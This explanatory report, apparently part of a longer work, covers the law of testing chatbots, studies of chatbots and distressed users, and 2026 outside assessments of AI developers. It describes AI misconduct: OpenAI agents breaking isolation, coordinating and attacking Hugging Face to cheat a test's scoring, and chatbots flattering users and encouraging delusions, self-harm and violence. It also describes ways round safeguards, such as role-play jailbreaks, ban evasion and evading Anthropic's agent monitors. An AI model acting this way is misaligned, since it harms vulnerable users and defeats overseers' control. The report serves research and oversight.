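None of this stops a company from closing an account. *Van Buren* interprets a hacking statute, and a company can stop serving a customer without relying on it. Facebook ended the NYU team's access to its tools in 2021 without going to court.

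The terms of service are also a contract, so a company can sue a researcher for breaking them even if the researcher has committed no crime. By late 2023, more than 100 researchers had said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk, according to a news headline that Longpre and colleagues cite.

X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit led by Imran Ahmed, that July. CCDH had published reports on hate speech on the platform, and X accused it of breaking the platform's terms by scraping posts and of improperly using another organization's login to a commercial tool. X wanted CCDH to pay for the tens of millions of dollars in advertising revenue that X said it had lost after the reports.

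A federal judge in California dismissed *X Corp. v. CCDH* in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the Center for Countering Digital Hate for its speech. Advertisers had left X because of what the group's reports said, not because of the scraping itself, and X had not claimed that the reports were defamatory. X appealed. The ruling doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

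The court's reasoning would help a researcher who publishes accurate results about a chatbot. A few thousand paid queries cost the operator almost nothing, so it would have trouble proving a large loss without counting the effect of the publication. But the ruling did not make terms of service unenforceable. A researcher who overloads a service, or takes data the company sells, may cause a loss unrelated to speech. Even a defendant who wins has to pay for a lawyer, unless her university provides one.

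### Section 1201 and the 2024 petition

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It can apply even when the person's use of the work would be lawful. Some of the software behind a chatbot is probably under copyright, so researchers worried that getting past its safety filters might count as circumvention.

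Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already had one. A 2023 petition asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI, because the existing exemption might not cover flaws unrelated to security. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, some of whom had written the safe harbor paper, supported the proposed exemption and wanted to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement in a model's output.

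The groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that an exemption for AI systems could apply to their locks, because manufacturers were adding AI to players and televisions. Other opponents argued that the researchers had not named any lock they needed to break, and that their real difficulty was the terms of service.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended against the exemption. She limited her analysis to generative AI that companies run on their own servers, since all the reported problems concerned such services. She found the research valuable and probably lawful as fair use, the rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. But she concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle, because a company that controls a service can close a researcher's account whether or not an exemption exists.

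The safe harbor paper argued that researchers also needed the technical safe harbor because legal protection does not prevent suspensions. The Register quoted the sentence about suspensions as evidence that a legal exemption would not solve the researchers' problem.

She also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. One team had to limit its experiment on breaking the safeguards of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The team blamed rate limits and the suspensions that followed repeated attempts, and did not mention copyright law. It reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Southen had completed his project despite the bans, and Midjourney had not threatened him with a section 1201 claim for opening new accounts.

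The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, supported an exemption and gave more weight than the Register did to academics who described a chilling effect. The Register's standard was demanding, because research that never happened is hard to document, but she did not require proof of a threatened lawsuit. The exemption's supporters offered no statement from a researcher who had dropped a specific project because of section 1201, though even one would have been much better evidence than general accounts of fear.

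The Librarian of Congress followed the Register of Copyrights' advice in full and refused the proposed exemption for AI security research, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, a senior official at the Office, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

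### What the Register said about common techniques

To explain the refusal of the exemption, the Register reviewed the ways researchers get around a chatbot's restrictions. She concluded that most of these methods probably don't violate section 1201, so the petitioners now have a published legal analysis that largely supports them.

| Technique | Likely violation of section 1201? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
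| Breaking into a password system | Possibly | A password controls access to the service |
| Opening a new account after a ban | No | The researcher enters valid login details |
| Pausing between queries to avoid a rate limit | No | Pausing complies with the limit |
| Switching internet (IP) addresses to avoid a rate limit | No, though the evidence was thin | The limit does not control access to a copyrighted work |
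| Wording prompts to defeat safeguards | No | The service processes them like other prompts |
| Retraining a model so that its safeguards weaken | No | Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control |

Under the statute, a measure controls access to a work if reaching the work ordinarily requires a user to supply information, or apply a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority. A password fits this definition. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that logging in with valid details isn't circumvention, even if the person had no permission to use them.

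Unlike a password, a rate limit only requires the user to slow down. OpenAI's documentation explained how to add increasingly long pauses after an error. The Register addressed switching IP addresses by citing a 2016 case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain internet providers. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

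Chatbot safeguards include filters that check prompts or answers, hidden instructions that the operator adds to each conversation (usually called a system prompt), and training by developers to make the model refuse certain requests. The Register reasoned that none of these requires a key, because an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts gets through. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

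For example, a prompt written to defeat the safeguards may use a role-play to ask a question about malware that the chatbot would otherwise refuse. The Register of Copyrights saw no evidence that the service handled such a prompt differently from any other. Adding a string of seemingly random text to a forbidden request came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this qualified.

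Retraining also made it harder for a company to sue. Researchers had shown that customers could accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting the model to a harmless task, which made it hard to argue that the training was a lock.

NTIA agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of prompts. NTIA thinks that tricking a chatbot into revealing a system prompt its developer trained it to keep secret circumvents an access control. This matters to researchers who need to know a chatbot's exact configuration.

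The Register's analysis does not bind a court, and she based it on what she called a limited record. She also said she was not endorsing researchers who open new accounts after a ban. She cautioned that granting an exemption for conduct that is already lawful could imply that everything outside the exemption is illegal.

### The rulemaking now open

Supporters had until August 24, 2026, to petition again in the next three-year cycle. On October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice sorting the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters' comments and evidence are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The resulting exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

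It is not yet clear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter, names six, which concern captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, but does not name the other four.

If there is such a class, its supporters will need the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a project abandoned because of section 1201. They will also have to answer a concern the Register raised but didn't need to settle. Earlier exemptions were meant for devices and works that people had lawfully acquired, while AI researchers wanted to test software on a company's servers without its permission. The Register worried about the cost of heavy use to companies that offer free or cheap services.

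The security research exemption is on course for renewal, according to Gayed. It will probably not help much with chatbots, because it covers lawfully acquired devices and systems whose owner or operator has authorized the research. In 2024 the Register also declined NTIA's request to interpret it as covering some trustworthiness research.

### HackerOne's framework and the EU code

Companies can give some of this protection voluntarily. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues claims against them.

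These promises are close to the legal ones proposed in 2024. The announcement does not list a promise to keep accounts open, although a company that has waived a term would have less reason to suspend someone for breaking it. The promises apply only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital runs a chatbot built on another company's model, a safe harbor from the model's developer may not cover tests of the hospital's chatbot.

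The announcement does not name any company that has adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers choose separately whether to adopt the framework. Researchers should therefore check that a company's own policy includes the commitment before relying on it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers more to a smaller group. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

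As part of monitoring these models after release, signatories promise to give enough independent outside evaluators adequate free access, including to the most capable versions on the market and the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Each company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It does not have to provide this access for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

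Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings. In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, under which the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless exceptional circumstances require a longer wait, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

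Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the customary 90 days. The ban on technical retaliation also addresses account suspensions, which HackerOne's announcement does not mention. But the company chooses the evaluators and has considerable room to decide how many are adequate. Someone who tests the public product without being chosen probably can't rely on these promises.

### One test under all of these rules

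Suppose a team at an American university suspects that a chatbot discriminates by name when recruiters ask it to screen job applications. The team thinks it recommends rejecting 10% of applicants with one set of names and 12% of equally qualified applicants with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 applications per group,

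or roughly 7,700 in total. The chatbot sometimes declines to judge applicants, so the team puts its requests inside a role-play. It also opens several accounts in the names of invented recruiters to avoid the rate limit. Both steps break the terms of service.

| Protection | Risk it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Sandvig*, *Van Buren* and the 2022 charging policy | Federal prosecution for breaking the terms | State charges, a civil suit, account bans |
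| The Register's 2024 analysis | A copyright claim over the role-play or extra accounts | A court may disagree; contract claims and bans |
| HackerOne's framework, if the company has adopted it | A lawsuit by the company | Possible account bans; systems the company doesn't control |
| A technical safe harbor, if the company offers one | An account ban during the test | A lawsuit |
| The EU code, if the company has chosen the team as an evaluator | Lawsuits, bans and long delays to publication | Access may not extend to this topic |

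The last row would probably not help this team. The EU code focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it gives a company little reason to choose evaluators who study hiring.

Without a promise from the company, the team's most likely problem is a ban. If the company closed the accounts halfway through the study, the chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to about 50%. The team could open new accounts, as Southen did, but if the company had changed the model by then, the two halves of the data would describe different systems.

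The team could instead ask the company for permission before starting. Written permission would remove most of the legal risk and the need for invented recruiters. But the company would then know which accounts belonged to the researchers and could treat their queries differently from those of real recruiters. An approved university API key has the same weakness. To check for this, the team would have to send some of the same applications through ordinary accounts that the company could not recognize, and the permission would have to cover those accounts too.

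## Chatbots and users in mental distress

Some people tell a chatbot that they want to die, that strangers are watching them, or that they prefer it to their friends. A bad reply can do serious harm, but these conversations are private and a tiny share of all use, so outsiders can hardly find them by sampling. Researchers have studied the problem with scripted prompts and user-donated conversations, and in joint work with OpenAI, which has also published its own estimates.

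### Scripted prompts

A scripted test needs only black-box access. In 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research institute, put 30 questions about suicide, which experts had sorted by risk, to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team asked each chatbot every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses. According to a 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Across this study and three others, the review found that chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk but failed systematically in between.

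Repeating each question shows how consistently a chatbot answers it, but 30 questions are a small sample of what suicidal people ask. Counting direct answers also treats a kind refusal that includes a helpline number the same as a curt one.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, asked chatbots to rate possible replies to a suicidal person and compared the ratings with those of expert suicidologists. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude did better than trained mental health professionals had done on the same test, ChatGPT did about as well as counselors with a master's degree, and Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the replies more favorably than the experts did. Developers that use one model to grade another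 may therefore get grades that are too lenient.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues asked whether chatbots could replace therapists. They wrote two prompts for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive-compulsive behavior. In one prompt, the user mentions losing his job and then asks about tall bridges in New York, and an appropriate reply gives no examples. In another prompt, the user wonders why people treat him normally when he is "actually dead", and an appropriate reply tells him he is alive.

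The team tested GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models. It gave them detailed instructions drawn from clinical guidelines, which greatly improved their replies. It also inserted the prompts at various points in real therapy transcripts to give the models a conversation to respond to. GPT-4o graded each reply by answering a narrow yes-or-no question about it, and two team members checked this method on 100 replies.

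Even with this help, the models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, while sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. The models replied appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so for delusions only about 45% of the time. None of the models told the user who said he was dead that he was alive, though all of them invited him to say more.

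The comparison with therapists makes it hard to dismiss the prompts as unfair. But each symptom's score depends on only two prompts, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt inserted into someone else's therapy session may not follow naturally from the preceding conversation.

Five commercial chatbots, most of them sold or labeled as therapists, replied appropriately only about half the time. The worst was Noni, from the therapy platform 7cups, at around 40%, or four of ten prompts. With so few prompts, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The results therefore show that these products could fail badly, but they don't support a ranking.

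The same team gave the models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asked, for example, whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. This is weaker evidence of danger to patients because, as the researchers concede, survey answers may not predict other behavior. A model that answers "not willing" might still treat a person with schizophrenia well in conversation.

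All of these tests used chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has since withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nobody can repeat McBain's test on it.

### Conversations that users donated

Tests with scripted prompts usually cover a single reply, but people who became delusional while using a chatbot often describe weeks of conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. Jared Moore of Stanford University led both this study and the one on therapists.

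From September 2025 to January 2026, the team advertised a survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Volunteers could describe their experience and upload their chat logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. Chatbot users could hand over conversations from before the study began without needing any company's agreement, whereas the browser extension that copied Facebook ads could record only what appeared after a volunteer installed it.

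The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes, or labels for behaviors such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the team had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and score how well each code fit, from 0 to 10. The team applied most codes at a score of 7 or higher, but required at least 9 for those about harm.

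Members of the team coded 560 messages to check the model, which agreed with their majority view 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.57 between the model and the human majority, compared with 0.61 among the humans. Agreement varied widely between codes. The model's kappa was 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so the counts for that code are unreliable.

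Two researchers read every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed, such as indirect references to suicide.

Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way (the figure is more than 70% in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another). All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or a close friendship with it.

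When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. The paper's text also gives the share of encouragement as 17%, apparently a mix-up with the figure for discouragement. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back and then take revenge. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

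Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to write them. The team describes the result as a correlation and calls for studies that could establish the cause.

The sample is far from representative. Everyone in it had reported harm and was able and willing to share private conversations, or had a relative who was. The team also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so every remaining log had some. More importantly, the study had no comparison group of users who had come to no harm. If chatbots flatter ordinary users just as often, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 became delusional. The logs are strong evidence that chatbots have encouraged delusions and, in a few cases, self-harm,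 but not of how often this happens among all users.

Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. The team found sycophancy and delusional content with both but had too little data to compare them. OpenAI gave the project a gift, and OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models. The unflattering findings suggest that this support didn't lead to a favorable result.

### Working with OpenAI

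In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users. In one, they controlled how people used the chatbot, and in the other, OpenAI analyzed how its customers were already using it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive checking.

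Voice users ended up slightly less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. For the engaging voice, the difference was 0.11 points on a five-point scale. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels or, for dependence, their levels after the first week. This doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use. Something else, such as a breakup during the month, could have made a person both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

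Overall, participants became a little less lonely and also socialized less. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

The trial was also far too small to study crises. OpenAI later estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a group of 981 would include one or two such people. The trial can provide evidence about ordinary loneliness and dependence, but almost none about the failures that lead to lawsuits.

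The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier was a prompt asking a language model whether, for example, the user was seeking emotional support or the chatbot had used a pet name. The study compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small group did so in more than half of their conversations. A survey of a random sample of users could easily have missed this group.

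To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. The classifiers produced only labels, which OpenAI stored without the text for this study. OpenAI linked the labels to users' internal account numbers to follow people over time and compare their conversations with their answers to a voluntary survey.

This method stops curious employees from reading users' conversations, but it also prevents the kind of check that led Moore's team to reject more than a third of the messages flagged as violent in the donated logs. In the study of ChatGPT's customers, nobody could read the flagged conversations to find out how many labels were wrong. Phang and colleagues had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and they describe the results as broad statistics, not precise descriptions of individual conversations. The labels did roughly match the survey, since people who considered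 ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often.

Only OpenAI's staff analyzed the customers' conversations. MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions and worked with OpenAI on the design and analysis of the trial. Researchers from both organizations wrote both papers, and the two organizations also wrote and published a joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Both were willing to publish these results, but their publication doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had objected to one of them. OpenAI released its classifier prompts, so researchers can apply them to their own logs.

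### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis, a figure that outsiders can't produce, and how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the replies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
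| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Replies that passed OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning or intent comes to about 1.2 million people a week. This figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harms, because many of them would have been suicidal without it and some may have received good advice.

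The number is also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose the true share is 0.05%, or 400,000 people, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 incorrectly. The total would be 0.14% of users, close to OpenAI's figure, even though the true number was a third as large. A detector that missed many indirect messages would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI explains this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but the post doesn't give the detector's error rates.

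Outsiders also couldn't check the improvements. They had neither the conversations nor the test prompts, and the clinicians who rated the replies belonged to OpenAI's own network. The automated tests suggest a larger improvement than the clinicians found. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. These results don't contradict each other, because the automated test used an earlier GPT-5 as its starting point and the clinicians used GPT-4o. But readers who saw only the 92% pass rate on the automated test would probably think the problem was closer to solved than the clinicians' ratings suggest. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies.

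### What lawsuits have added

Lawsuits have made public some conversations that researchers could not have obtained. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, as chatbots in the donated logs also sometimes discouraged self-harm and sometimes encouraged it.

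If the complaint is right about the flags, the company's detector worked but the company responded inadequately to its flags. Testing with scripted prompts could not establish this, because testers see the chatbot's replies but not the internal flags.

In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. A complaint presents one side's selection of the evidence, and people who sue are no more typical of ChatGPT's users than people who donate their chat logs. But courts, unlike universities, can order a company to produce internal documents and its employees to testify under oath, although a case may settle before any of this evidence becomes public.

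### Consent and other people's privacy

Participants in the MIT trial explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data, and an ethics board approved the trial. For the 3 million conversations, OpenAI relied on its data policy and on having no people read the text. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be able to choose whether to take part in experiments on their emotional well-being. It is reasonable to treat the conversation analysis differently, since it didn't change what anyone saw. But a label that marks an account holder as possibly dependent on a chatbot is sensitive information, even without the text of the conversations.

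An ethics board also approved the study of donated logs, and the team removed identifying details before analysis. But a user's consent doesn't cover everyone mentioned in the log. A user who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage also reveals a spouse's secrets, and the spouse might recognize the story even with every name removed. Users' relatives donated some of the logs. US rules on human-subjects research protect only living people, so after a user dies, the protection of their privacy depends largely on the judgment of the family and the researchers.

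Moore and colleagues have decided not to release the full logs. This protects donors and the people they wrote about, but prevents other researchers from recoding the messages to check the results. The team has published its codes and software, so others can apply the method to new logs. Using Gemini involved a further compromise, because Google's model had to process the de-identified messages.

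### What changed, and what prompted it

OpenAI's clearest link to research is in its safety tests. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI says its definitions of emotional reliance build on its "prior work", probably the studies with MIT. The next month, it included both tests in the system card for GPT-5.1, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. Outsiders can now compare OpenAI's scores across models, though they can't run the tests themselves.

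In the same post, OpenAI credits more than 170 clinicians with helping to improve the model's replies but doesn't name any outside study of chatbots as a reason for the changes. The scripted tests from RAND and Stanford may have influenced OpenAI, but the post contains no direct evidence of this.

Other changes followed press reports and lawsuits more closely. One week after the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the plan would strengthen protections for teenagers, let users add trusted contacts and send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and later announced an end to open-ended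 role-play for users under 18. The timing suggests that the lawsuits and their publicity mattered, although both companies may have already been working on some of these measures. The seven lawsuits filed in November could not have caused OpenAI's October update, which preceded them.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (quoted by Moore and colleagues). State legislatures had already begun to act. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

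California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. Setzer's mother had campaigned for the bill. From July 2027, the law requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their procedures and say how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, without identifying anyone.

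The California reports will make public the number of crisis referrals, which companies have so far released only voluntarily. But that number will rise if more people use a chatbot, if more of them are in crisis or if the detector becomes more sensitive, and readers won't be able to tell which happened. The reports also won't show how many users in crisis received no referral, which is the failure the law is meant to prevent. Estimating that would require someone outside the company to examine a sample of conversations that the detector didn't flag. Similarly, Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories.

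## The 2026 investigations inside AI companies, and who was admitted

Someone from outside a company has to see its detectors at work to find out what they miss. In March 2026, Anthropic let one researcher spend three weeks examining the systems that watch its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running software themselves. In July and August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, OpenAI admitted three investigators for a total of six days. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) count these as the first two embedded assessments of a leading AI developer's internal systems.

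The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Both assessments covered what models do inside the company rather than how they behave with customers. They are still relevant to research on deployed systems because they show what a developer will let outsiders see and publish.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Developers use agents, sometimes with access to sensitive systems, to write code, run experiments and train other models. Monitors, many of them models themselves, read records of what the agents do and flag anything that looks harmful. METR's researcher attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring to see whether harmful activity could get past it.

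Some agent activity never reached the monitors, and fairly simple tricks made the monitors misclassify activity that did. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, called another flaw "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Nobody testing Claude through the public interface could have found these flaws, because they were in software that customers never use.

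In its account, METR doesn't mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised a flag. The response to a flag can fail even when the monitor works, as the complaint in the Raine case alleges happened at OpenAI.

METR announced the exercise in a short post on March 26 and gave more detail in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies answered a long questionnaire and let METR publish without their approval. The report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. METR states that, except where noted, none of the omitted material was important to the report's conclusions. Readers cannot check this claim, but METR had at least seen the omitted material.

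Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 to check for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer depends on the company's account of its systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, the attack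 seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that the agents could cheat it.

METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on July 29, and the investigators arrived that evening. OpenAI set the period under study as June 26 to July 13. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

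The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, both of which OpenAI had described publicly. The report therefore contains a lot about what the agents did in one week and very little about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

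| Evidence | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | A copy of the main message board | A small share sent by other routes |
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning | Parts of most transcripts, and exact times for nearly all actions |
| The main model involved | Its transcripts | Any way to query it |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | Data sets that OpenAI supplied on request | Direct access to the data |
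| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Questions outside the agreed scope |
| Computing | About $400,000 of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | Enough time to check most of its analysis by hand |

The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clarify how it had put the data together and then to supply more. The return visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way contains mostly attackers, so the team couldn't use it to tell how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

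The extra time also let the investigators correct a misreading. They had assumed that names recurring in the messages referred to project phases. On the third visit they learned that the names belonged to agents, usually ones that had assigned work to many others.

### Which findings the limits weaken

The report's best-supported finding is that the agents coordinated on a large scale. To check for missing transcripts, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If agents outside the set had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match, which would have been hard to miss.

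Explanations of why the agents behaved this way are weaker, because the investigators could not run the model responsible. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR thinks impossible tasks helped cause the cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with such tasks searched widely for other ways to pass. This explanation is plausible, and a direct test would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheats. One researcher suggested another possible factor, that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreement did not allow METR to investigate this.

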